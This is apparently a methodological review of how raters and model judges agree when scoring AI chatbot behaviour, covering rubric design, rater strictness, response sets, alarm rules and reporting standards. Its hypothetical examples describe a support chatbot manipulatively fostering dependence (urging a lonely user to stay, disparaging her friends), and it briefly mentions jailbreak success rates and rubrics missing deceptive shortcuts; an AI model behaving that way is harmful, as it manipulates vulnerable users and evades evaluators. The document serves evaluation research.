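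On all three datasets, rewriting the contested clauses led to lower agreement with human raters than rewriting the control clauses. The differences were small (0.022, 0.007 and 0.012), and all three intervals include zero. If the effect is real, it may be because the editor settled each ambiguity without knowing which meaning the human raters had in mind. The judges could then all follow the new wording and still agree less with the human raters. The VERA-MH team, by contrast, had clinicians' advice about what should count as a failure when it narrowed its criteria.

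The comparison with the original rubric tests two changes at once, the rewriting and the presentation of each quality as a list of clauses. On SummEval, the list format alone lowered the correlation with experts from 0.501 to 0.480. From there, rewriting the contested clauses raised it to 0.494, and rewriting the control clauses raised it to 0.516. These differences may be due to chance, but the rewriting may also have helped slightly, with the list format hiding the benefit.

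One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the reply had failed, but its verdict was a pass, probably because the criterion is worded negatively. A measure of agreement between these two judges would count their shared error as a success.

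### The gap between model judges and people

The SummEval result fits earlier evidence that model judges can share a standard that human raters don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation for pairs of model judges, pairs of human raters, and pairs with one of each.

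| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but judges agreed with people much less. The gap was smaller for task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as the only criterion with a verifiable answer. Averaging scores from more judges did not close the gap on the first two criteria, because the average moved towards the judges' shared standard.

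The gap was wider when model judges chose the better of two answers to health questions. Kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. There is no figure for agreement between people on this task, so some of the gap could come from inconsistent human labels.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports an even larger difference from a small pilot. Raters read 90 research questions about astronomy and judged how far later papers had answered them. The two human raters, a professional annotation team and Mao, who is not an expert, had a kappa of 0.17, though two specialists might have agreed better. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the annotation team. A researcher who had checked the models only against each other would have concluded that the scores were fairly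 reliable.

Comparing model judges with human raters can also make the judges look too good. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158 with one another, while the model judge had a correlation of 0.715 with their average score. An average of 16 people's scores is much less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to correlate with. By a standard formula, a typical expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge's correlation was still about twice that, but the two published figures suggest it was more than four times as high as an expert's.

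Mukherjee and colleagues found that the choice of human reference could reverse a result. On task quality, comparing judges with the average of three people raised the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 correlation between individual people. When they compared a judge and a person with the same reference, people had a slightly higher correlation with it than judges did.

Model judges and people don't always differ this much. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, pairs of people decided whether each of 90 replies committed a specific violation. They agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.76, and the model judge agreed with them almost as closely. Each yes-or-no question covered one named violation, so it was much narrower than a general judgment of quality.

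### The missing test of safety

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of missing a costly violation is what matters in a safety-critical task. They propose choosing criteria to minimise this chance, with more weight on more costly violations, but have not tested the idea. Their main results concern the quality of reports, summaries or conversation, as do those of Luan and colleagues and most of Han and Kim's.

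*Thumb on the scale* (2026) warns that rubrics tuned for agreement could miss behaviour such as deceptive shortcuts, but it did not test this. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on clinical evaluations, adds that experts can disagree widely because only some of them have noticed a hazard. If so, a filter that removes low-agreement criteria would remove the one that let those experts report the hazard. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, for example, such a filter would have removed the criterion on boundaries and disclaimers first.

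A direct test would be to remove the criteria that raters agree on least and check whether the evaluation still catches known failures. Researchers could start with 400 conversations in which a support chatbot behaved well and add a failure to half of them. In some, the chatbot would leave out the crisis number, and in others it would gradually discourage the user from seeing her friends. Clinicians would score all 400 on the full rubric without knowing which ones had been altered. The researchers would use a separate set of conversations to measure how well clinicians agreed on each criterion.

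The researchers would then count the failures caught by the full rubric, by a version without the least reliable criteria, and by versions with the same number of criteria removed at random. The random versions are needed for comparison because removing any criterion can let some failures through. If the version without the least reliable criteria missed more failures than the random versions did, that would be evidence that removing criteria for low agreement does more harm than removing them at random. The researchers could use the unaltered conversations to check whether removing the unreliable criteria had at least reduced false alarms. All this would take little extra work, since every version could use the same set of scores.

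No published study seems to have done all of this, but some have done parts of it. *EverydayBench* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on everyday digital work, planted 472 errors, such as altered figures and swapped citations. A judge with a single prompt caught 80.7% of them, a judge that used only the rubric caught 83.1%, and the benchmark's full method caught 90.7%. The full method also raised false alarms on 14 of 120 unaltered items. The other two methods have no false-alarm figures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the full method caught more errors partly because it was more likely to flag any item, altered or not.

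*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* comes closest to testing the removal of contested criteria. Its benchmark rejected 12 replies that had each failed only one criterion, and removing the three criteria responsible would have caused it to accept all 12. But the researchers chose those criteria for reasons other than rater disagreement. They also counted the 12 acceptances as mistakes because the full rubric had rejected the replies, so the result depends on the full rubric being right.

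*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) offers a way to estimate what a rubric would lose if a criterion were removed, without running the whole experiment. The researchers changed a reply so that it failed one criterion it had previously passed, then checked whether its results on other criteria changed too. In a rubric written by experts, the result on at least one other criterion changed for 53% of the criteria tested. Removing any of the remaining 47% would have hidden the failure. An evaluator could do the same with dependence by making the support chatbot's replies more possessive and checking whether the results on any of the more reliable criteria change.

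Researchers can only plant failures that they already recognise, so planted failures leave out the warm replies that clinicians disagree about. To find out whether an evaluation misses harm in those cases, researchers would need to follow what happened to the users.

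## Ways to keep assessing behaviour that raters score inconsistently

Evaluators have to decide what to do with an unreliable criterion before studies of what happened to users are available. They can keep the criterion and collect more scores, change the question, correct the scores statistically, or draw a different kind of conclusion from them. Each of these methods addresses only some causes of disagreement.

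### More raters

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out part of their random error. The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much the average gains:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater's score, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average. To find how many raters an evaluation needs, one can rearrange it:

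k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

A criterion with a single-rater ICC of 0.269, close to the better criteria in the psychiatrists' study, needs 7 raters to reach 0.70. A criterion with an ICC of 0.087, the psychiatrists' figure for boundaries and disclaimers, needs 25. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 raters for the first criterion and 42 for the second.

These numbers are uncertain because a small study estimates r poorly. The confidence interval for the 0.087 estimate ran from 0.051, which would require 44 raters, to 0.123, which would require 17. Twenty-five psychiatrists would also have to give 9,000 scores in total to cover the study's 360 replies on that one criterion.

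When raters already agree, adding more of them improves reliability very little. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored the same 300 chatbot responses, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. The study reports a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

A survey by Kraus and Kroll shows that averaging can be useful even when individual agreement is poor. To choose between two filters that decide which questions reach a company's chatbot, they picked 50 questions that only the stricter filter would block. Eighty people, recruited to resemble the chatbot's users, judged whether the questions called for an opinion or a value judgment. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, below all the usual cut-offs. But each question had about 16 answers, and if alpha is treated as a rough estimate of r,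 the reliability of a single answer, the averages had a reliability of about 0.81. Most of the questions leaned towards "yes", so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

Averaging scores does not settle a disagreement about standards. Suppose 60% of clinicians would pass a warm reply from the support chatbot because it comforts an isolated user, and 40% would fail it because it doesn't point her towards other people. A majority of 25 randomly chosen clinicians will pass the reply about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pass it about 98% of the time. The larger panel gives a more repeatable result, but 40% of clinicians would still fail the reply, and the extra scores are not evidence that they are wrong.

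### Changing what raters are asked

When a criterion is worded vaguely, evaluators can split it into parts that raters can observe. Kraus and Kroll borrow a scale from content analysis that helps to show the limits of this approach. *Manifest content*, at one end, is visible on the surface, such as how often a name appears in a document. *Latent pattern content* allows clear instructions but leaves some room for reasonable disagreement, as with an ambiguous photograph. *Latent projective content*, at the other end, requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist.

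"Fosters dependence" is close to the projective end, but part of it can be replaced with questions that require less interpretation. Raters could answer separately whether the chatbot criticised the user's friends, urged her not to leave, claimed to need her, or mentioned anyone else she could talk to. They will probably agree on these questions more often than on whether the chatbot fosters dependence.

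However, the parts may not cover all of the behaviour. A chatbot could pass all four and still encourage dependence by being always available and agreeable. Somebody also has to decide how many failed parts make a failed reply, which can bring back the original dispute. Small disagreements also add up. If two raters agree 95% of the time on each part, independently of the other parts, they will give the same four answers only 81% of the time.

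One safeguard is to keep asking the broad question about a sample of transcripts. If experts often object to replies that passed every part, the parts leave something out. Clearer wording may not bring scores closer to expert judgment, since the experiments that rewrote contested clauses found little sign that it did.

When raters lack a fact they need, they should be given more context. For the support chatbot, this could mean earlier conversations, the user's age, or what the product tells users about itself. The right context depends on what is being evaluated. If it is the chatbot's judgment, raters should see what the chatbot had access to and no more. Otherwise, raters who learn that a user was later admitted to hospital may blame the chatbot for missing a danger it could not have known about. If it is the effect on the user, raters need the fuller history, but should not treat every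 bad outcome as the chatbot's mistake. Longer histories also take more time to read and expose more of a user's private life.

The evidence that adding context helps raters agree is mostly indirect. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often when a user's message left out information, but nobody supplied the information to see whether they then agreed. A fuller history could also reveal that raters apply different standards, which may have been hidden while they were guessing at the missing details.

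#### Comparing two replies

Evaluators can also replace scores with *pairwise comparisons*. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the one that fosters more dependence. This removes the effect of some raters being consistently stricter than others, because raters who rank replies in the same order will make the same choices, however strict they are.

Comparing two replies shows which is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. If every chatbot in the evaluation encourages users to drop their friends, one of them still ranks first. An evaluator can add a reference reply that a panel has judged barely acceptable, and compare every chatbot's reply with it. The panel still has to agree on which reply is barely acceptable, but only once per message. Using a reference also reduces the number of comparisons for each message. With 20 chatbots, there are 190 pairs to compare, but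 only 20 comparisons with a reference.

Raters with different standards will disagree about pairs as well. A clinician who values comfort will choose the warm reply, while one who worries about isolation will choose the reply that suggests calling a friend. Model judges bring further problems. *Who can we trust?* (2026) finds that the performance of several model judges in making comparisons varies substantially between tasks, and that their preferences can be biased and inconsistent. It warns against combining their votes as though all the judges were equally reliable. In the pairwise comparisons of health answers described earlier, model judges also agreed much more with one another than with people.

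### Correcting for strict raters

Evaluators who need scores instead of comparisons can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it. Suppose a strict rater gives one chatbot an average of 2.5 and a lenient rater gives another an average of 3.5. Both raters also scored the same 20 transcripts, and on those the strict rater was 1.2 points lower on average. Adding 1.2 to the first chatbot's average gives 3.7, which is higher than the second chatbot's 3.5.

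Unless raters score some of the same transcripts, nobody can tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or a bad chatbot. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore stress overlap between raters. They suggest that three to five people rate each reply, but add that this isn't enough if one group of raters scores replies that nobody outside the group sees.

Their rater model, the version of the Rasch model introduced earlier, makes the same correction as the subtraction but works with the odds of each score. It also estimates whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale. One of their 15 raters stood out both for avoiding the ends and for being strict, and had scored the AI model that moved to the top after the correction.

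That change in ranking is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. Most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Correcting for strictness should therefore have made little difference to the order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately to each source, because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a factor. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, and they don't explain how they linked them. They present the analysis as a proof of concept, which seems right.

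Model judges differ in strictness too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the severity of 12 model judges marking Brazilian exam essays varied by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) had four judges score the same stored replies to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. All four found that the same version of the attack worked better, but the success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four, partly because they treated half-finished harmful code differently. An evaluator can therefore trust a comparison made with one judge more than that judge's absolute scores. Nagl and colleagues corrected for strictness by subtracting each model judge's average difference from the human reviewers before comparing pass rates.

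All these corrections assume that raters measure the same quality and differ only in how they use the scale. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it gives each reply a single underlying human preference score and seeks to explain a model judge's departures from that score.

Suppose one clinician scores a warm reply 5 and one that suggests turning to a friend 2, while her colleague scores them 2 and 5. Both clinicians average 3.5, so a model that adjusts for rater severity would estimate that they are equally strict and leave their scores unchanged. It would also rate the two replies as equally good, which neither clinician believes. With more data, the disagreement may show up as one clinician's scores fitting the model poorly. It would be wrong to retrain or remove that clinician before asking what standard she was applying.

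### Reporting a disagreement about standards

When raters hold different standards, the simplest way to report their scores honestly is to give the distribution. "Sixty per cent of clinicians passed this reply" is more informative than "pass". The split is still hard to interpret, because it could come from two groups with firm views or from one group that was guessing.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argued that designers need to know who disagrees as well as how many people do. They were writing about software that detects toxic comments. It normally learns from majority votes, so it adopts the views of whichever group supplied most of the labels. They cite one such classifier whose ROC-AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly counted labels from people outside the majority.

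Jury learning requires the designer to state whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each rater in the dataset would label a new comment. The designer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, with seats divided among ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit this description, predicts their votes, and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

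Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the default juries from a large existing dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed the software's decision on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore affects the decisions, but whether the new decisions were better depends on whose judgment ought to count.

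The jurors' votes are also only predictions. The average error in predicting an individual's rating fell from 1.05 with a standard classifier to 0.62, which is still large enough that a prediction could badly misrepresent someone. An evaluator with access to clinicians can avoid this by recruiting them as jurors, and can assign jury seats by clinical approach instead of demographic group.

Suppose clinicians who put comfort first pass a reply 80% of the time, and those who put outside relationships first pass it 30% of the time. A panel with six of each would have an average pass rate of 55%. Moving two of the 12 seats to the second group would lower it to 47%. The evaluator should fix the panel's composition before scoring, because a developer who could choose the panel after seeing the scores could use that choice to get the verdict it wanted.

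Publishing a separate result under each standard avoids having to divide the seats. The support chatbot might pass 85% of conversations under the first standard and 40% under the second. If another chatbot does worse under both, the dispute doesn't affect the ranking. If the order reverses from one standard to the other, readers can see that the ranking depends on which standard of good care is used.

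Two papers already use related practices. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports failures separately for two automated scoring standards rather than combining them into a consensus label. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares its model judge with each group of raters before pooling the groups.

Reporting separate results for each standard works only if the standards are real. To check this, evaluators should write each standard down and test whether new raters who hold it can apply it consistently. The three psychiatrists' explanations, for example, could supply standards to test. Reporting results separately also allows a developer to advertise only the most favourable one.

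### When one rater could defend two answers

Even a single clinician may think that a reply could reasonably pass or fail, depending on how she reads the criterion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most evaluations use *forced choice*, which hides the indeterminacy by making a rater pick one answer. With a *response set*, she instead marks every answer she considers reasonable.

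Suppose 30% of raters choose "harmful" under forced choice and 70% choose "not harmful". If every rater found only one answer reasonable, 30% think "harmful" is reasonable. But if half of those who chose "not harmful" would also have accepted "harmful", the share is 65% (30% plus 35%). The forced-choice scores are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) from forced-choice scores only if the task tells raters what to do when more than one answer seems right, for instance to choose "maybe".

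The missing information matters when a model judge replaces people. When either answer is acceptable, the judge might answer "harmful" while people answer "not harmful". They would then appear to disagree even though both would accept either answer. A judge can also give the same answers as people while differing on which other answers are acceptable. It could then have a high agreement score but make poor decisions when used to filter replies.

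Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 scoring tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice scores performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' own method. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small ranked first at scoring toxic comments under response sets but seventh of eight under forced choice.

The human ratings in this comparison are partly simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The team tried a range of assumptions about how often people who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments therefore show how much damage forced choice could do, but not how much it has done. The team could measure the same rate for the model judges, and it varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 on one fluency task.

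Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, and otherwise response sets, in which raters mark every reasonable answer. In their tests, about 100 items scored both ways were enough to estimate most of the information missing from existing forced-choice scores. Response sets may take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales, such as 1 to 100. It also assumes that raters resolve their doubts in broadly similar ways, which may not be true of clinicians from different schools.

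*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) combines scores from language models playing various kinds of rater with scores from a human sample that doesn't represent the intended population, to get a sound estimate of how that population would rate a system's quality. Someone still has to decide which population to use.

### Using a criterion as an alarm

With response sets, whoever uses the scores makes the final decision. A company that filters toxic comments might remove a comment if even a fifth of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. Similarly, evaluators can look more closely whenever one rater flags a problem under an unreliable safety criterion, while leaving that criterion out of the total score.

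Suppose three raters work independently, and each catches 60% of harms and wrongly flags 5% of safe transcripts. The probability that all three miss a harm is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so at least one catches it 93.6% of the time. The probability that all three correctly clear a safe transcript is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so at least one wrongly flags it 14.3% of the time. The last two columns show the expected results for 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which are harmful.

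| Rule for flagging | Real harms caught | False alarms | Harmful transcripts flagged | Safe transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 |
| Any of three raters | 94% | 14% | 19 | 140 |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 13 | 7 |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 4 | 0 |

Raters deciding by majority vote detect little more harm than a single rater does, and the vote mainly reduces false alarms. This is a drawback for an evaluator who mostly worries about missing harm, because the vote discards useful warnings when only one rater notices a problem.

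The "any rater" rule sends 159 transcripts for review, and only 19 of them are harmful. Compared with the majority rule, it produces about 23 more false alarms for each additional harm it catches. If a review takes ten minutes, those false alarms take just under four hours. Spending that time is reasonable to catch encouragement of suicide but hard to justify for a slightly cold tone. A second panel can read the 159 flagged transcripts with the full history and discuss them, which would be impractical for all 1,000.

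Evaluators should publish the second panel's findings rather than the alarm rate, which doesn't measure how often a chatbot does harm. In this example, a perfectly safe chatbot would still set off alarms on 14% of transcripts. The rate also rises with the size of the panel, reaching 23% with five raters, so alarm rates can't be compared between chatbots that had different numbers of raters.

The calculation assumes that raters miss harms independently, which is doubtful because some harms are harder to see than others. If each rater catches 90% of the obvious half of harms and 30% of the subtle half, the average is still 60%, but three raters together catch 83% instead of the 94% expected under independence. Three model judges may do even worse if they tend to miss the same harms. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked an automatic scorer against a second model, but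 describes the result as correlated evidence rather than an independent study because the two shared material and reference labels.

One very strict rater can also make an alarm useless. In the psychiatrists' study, an alarm triggered by any boundaries score of 2 or below would have flagged at least 92% of replies on psychiatrist C's scores alone. Asking raters to name the harm they expect and quote the words that would cause it would help reviewers tell whether a rater is warning about a particular reply or objecting to all of them.

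### Choosing a treatment

The table below combines the methods in this section with evidence from earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The last column gives the basis for each row.

| Cause of disagreement | Do reliable criteria cover the behaviour? | Possible harm | Treatment | What the row rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or random errors | No | Any | Train raters, add more and average their scores | The Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes unrelated errors |
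| Vague wording | No | Any | Split the criterion into observable parts, and ask the broad question on a sample | VERA-MH's revisions, which changed several things at once; the warning by Kraus and Kroll about over-defined concepts |
| Missing context | No | Any | Supply the context, or let raters answer "cannot tell" | An association in the HealthBench data; the theory of Guerdan and colleagues |
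| Different strictness, same ranking | No | Any | Use pairwise comparisons or correct for strictness, and set any pass mark separately | Arithmetic; one proof of concept by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish |
| Different standards, and someone has the authority to choose | No | Any | Choose a standard before scoring and name who chose it | VERA-MH's rules; Gordon and colleagues on explicit choice |
| Different standards, and nobody has that authority | No | Any | Report the result under each standard | Argument, with few examples in practice |
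| Any cause that remains after treatment | Yes or no | Severe | Keep the criterion as an alarm, followed by a second review | The arithmetic above, which assumes independent raters |
| Any cause that remains after treatment | Yes | Minor | Drop it, and check on later chatbots that it is still redundant | The two-behaviour calculation from test theory |
| Any cause that remains after treatment | No | Minor | Leave it out of the total and state that the behaviour was not assessed | The same calculation, for very low reliability; Messick's account of coverage |

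Most real criteria will fit several rows. Scores for dependence, for example, probably suffer from vague wording, missing history and raters' different standards. Fixing the wording and context first makes sense because it costs less than recruiting 25 clinicians and will show how much disagreement about standards remains.

It also makes sense to drop a criterion when it is irrelevant to the conclusion the evaluation is meant to support. A rule about mentioning brand names may matter to a company, but in an evaluation of suicide risk it only takes up the raters' time. Redundancy is a weaker reason to drop a criterion when the behaviour could seriously hurt someone, because keeping a criterion that is seldom triggered has little downside.

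## How to report rater agreement for complex AI behaviour

To judge how evaluators handled an unreliable criterion, readers need to know how well the raters agreed on it, but many papers leave this out. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long model-generated texts. Only 46% of the papers gave a figure for agreement between raters, as did 51% of those that mentioned having more than one rater.

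Research on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, has a similar gap. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) classified 55 papers on evaluating agents and related topics. Of these, 31 gave no measure of rater agreement that corrected for chance; 26 gave no measure at all, and five gave only the raw percentage. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, and a few involved no rating, so these counts don't describe the whole field. But the 31 papers include influential work such as the InstructGPT paper, which helped establish training on human feedback and reported only that its raters agreed 72% to 77% of the time.

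Jafari and colleagues write that most major papers on training with human feedback omit agreement statistics from their methods sections. They give no count, and they cite *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which is a general survey of the method's problems. The claim is plausible, but the counts by Mei and colleagues are better evidence.

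Papers also give little detail about how raters prepared. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described how researchers recruited the raters for 90.4% of tasks, but described any training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for only 34.1%. Researchers who used ratings to evaluate models gave fewer details than those who used them to build datasets.

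Model judges have made the problem more pressing. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of papers on text generation used a model judge in 2025, compared with less than 1% before 2023. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against people. That figure seems to be a share of all the year's papers, which would mean that about one in three of those that used a judge checked it.

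### Choosing what to score in a long transcript

The coding-agent transcripts in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) average 49,400 tokens (words and word fragments). Ordinary prose of that length would take about two and a half hours to read. Two careful raters can easily notice different events in such a long transcript, so evaluators have to decide whether to score each turn, each episode or the whole transcript.

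Scoring each turn shows where raters disagree. But most turns are harmless, so percent agreement will be high even if raters never agree about the few that matter. Raters who judge one turn at a time may also miss dependence that builds up over fifty turns.

A single score for the whole transcript can capture that build-up, but long transcripts give raters more chances to find fault. Suppose a transcript fails if any turn fosters dependence, and a rater wrongly flags a random 1% of harmless turns. That rater will fail about 10% of harmless transcripts with 10 turns and 45% of those with 60. Evaluators should therefore avoid comparing failure rates between chatbots whose conversations differ greatly in length.

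An episode might be everything from the user's first mention of loneliness until the subject changes. This keeps related turns together, but raters may disagree about where an episode begins, so someone needs to mark the boundaries before scoring starts. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by planting up to ten gaps or contradictions in a user's request for help with a scientific computation. It reports how often a model resolves every planted problem in a conversation and how often it resolves problems of each type. It separately counts cases where the model silently guessed the right answer without asking the user, which a score for the final result would hide.

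#### The same verdict for different reasons

Suppose two clinicians read a 60-turn conversation between the support chatbot and a lonely user, and both fail the chatbot for fostering dependence. The first cites turn 12, where the chatbot tells the user it is easier to talk to than her friends. The second thinks that was a harmless joke and cites turn 47, where the user says she is going to bed and the chatbot asks her to stay a little longer. The first thinks turn 47 was just friendly.

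The two clinicians' transcript scores agree perfectly, even though they found none of the same harms. If the developer stops the chatbot from asking users to stay, the second clinician will pass the next version, but the first will still fail it.

Evaluators can measure whether raters are failing transcripts for the same reason by having them cite the turn behind each failure. Suppose two clinicians each fail 30 of 100 transcripts, with 24 failed by both. Kappa is 0.71 and positive agreement is 80%. If the clinicians cite the same event in only 10 of the 24, and only those count as agreement, positive agreement falls to 33%. Positive agreement suits this purpose better than kappa because kappa depends on the number of non-events, and a transcript doesn't contain a definite number of them. Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as the same event, such as citations no more than one turn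 apart.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides a real example, although it compares a model judge with people. Both decided whether written solutions satisfied 664 rubric items, and which reasoning step each item concerned. They agreed on 89.3% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. When both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. The solutions had numbered steps, so agreement about events in a free conversation could well be lower.

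#### Criteria that seldom apply

Some criteria, such as the one about crisis numbers, apply only to certain transcripts. Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts and agree that the criterion doesn't apply to 80. They disagree about whether it applies to another five. They both score the remaining 15 and give nine of them the same score. If "not applicable" counts as a score, they agree on 89% of the transcripts, but they agree on only 60% of those they both scored. A report should give both figures, because raters can agree about when a criterion applies without agreeing about what satisfies it.

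Random samples contain few examples of rare failures. If 2% of conversations contain encouragement of self-harm, 200 random transcripts will include about four, and raters would have to read about 2,500 to find 50. Evaluators can search for transcripts that are likely to contain the failure, but the failure rate in that selection doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails in general, and the agreement figures describe only the selected transcripts. A search will also miss failures that nobody thought to look for, so the sample should include some random transcripts, and the report should give the number chosen each way.

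### What a report should contain

Readers need an agreement figure for each criterion, with a confidence interval that allows for clustering. Transcripts that share a simulated user or a source text tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Han and Kim list both items and clusters. Their 1,000 HealthBench items formed 890 clusters and were therefore almost independent, but their 400 news summaries came from only 25 articles. If scores for summaries of the same article had a correlation of 0.2, the 400 summaries would be worth about as much as 100 independent ones:

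400 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 100

The confidence interval would then be twice as wide as one calculated from 400 independent items. Evaluators can usually allow for this by resampling whole clusters instead of single items. In the VERA-MH validation study, for example, the 90 conversations involved only ten invented users, so an interval based on resampling conversations may be too narrow. Mei and colleagues calculated their own agreement from 155 answers per person, all about the same five papers.

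Evaluators should also publish the full table of paired scores, which shows how often two raters gave each combination of scores. Readers can use it to calculate a different coefficient or see whether raters differed by one point or four. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* includes such a table in its supplement. By contrast, *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) had three experts score 267 replies from 1 to 5, but calculated agreement after merging the scores into "inadequate" (1 or 2) and "adequate or better" (3 to 5). A 2 and a 3 therefore count as a disagreement, but a 3 and a 5 do not. This may suit a decision about minimum standards, but it doesn't show whether the experts could tell an adequate reply from an excellent one.

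The paired table also shows prevalence, which readers need because common agreement coefficients depend on it. If raters scored different numbers of transcripts or skipped some, the report should include those counts too.

The table should use the scores raters gave independently, before any discussion. Scores given after raters have settled their differences agree by definition, so they can serve as reference labels but are not evidence of reliability. Reliability figures should also exclude scores from anyone with inside knowledge. Nagl and colleagues had the person who wrote each legal problem grade the solutions, but left those grades out of the reliability figures because the writers knew the intended solution.

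Readers also need to know how many raters there were, what training they had, who employed them and whether they helped write the rubric. Raters who work for the same company may agree because they follow the same company policy. The report should give agreement separately for each system, because raters may find one chatbot's style harder to judge than another's.

The most important item for showing what a rubric covers is a list of every criterion the evaluators dropped or merged. Each entry should include the criterion's agreement figure, the behaviour it was meant to catch, and any remaining criterion that covers that behaviour. Without this list, a rubric that has lost its hardest criteria will simply look more reliable than one that kept them.

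Selecting criteria by agreement also makes the selected ones look more reliable than they are, because some will have passed the cut-off by luck. Evaluators who use a pilot study to select criteria should therefore measure agreement again on new transcripts.

Evaluators should explain why they chose a coefficient and state any threshold before scoring, so that they cannot choose a threshold their results happen to meet. Caban found that only 11 of the 55 papers used a suitable coefficient and stated a threshold and rationale. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that determine whether a system can be deployed.

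### Comparing a model judge with people

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well the people agreed with each other. Caban cites a preprint in which two human raters had a kappa of 0.835 with each other, while a single model judge had a kappa of 0.567 with human labels and a panel of three judges had 0.432. People could evidently score the task consistently, and the judges did much worse. Without the human figure, the judges' kappas might have seemed acceptable for a difficult task.

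Agreement among experts and agreement between experts and a model should be reported with the same statistic. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations, and a language model agreed with them on 95.7%. The study reports Cohen's kappa for pairs of experts but only percent agreement for the model, so readers cannot compare the two after correcting for chance. It also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.853 for the experts. With two categories, that adjustment doubles the proportion of agreement and subtracts 1, so it adds no information.

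#### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues proposed the *alternative annotator test* in 2025 to decide whether a model judge could replace a human rater. It requires at least three human raters. The evaluator leaves one out and checks, transcript by transcript, whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees better with the others. Ties count for both. The evaluator then subtracts an allowance from the omitted rater's result, because a judge is cheaper than a person, and the judge succeeds against that rater if it does significantly better than this reduced result. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, and the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

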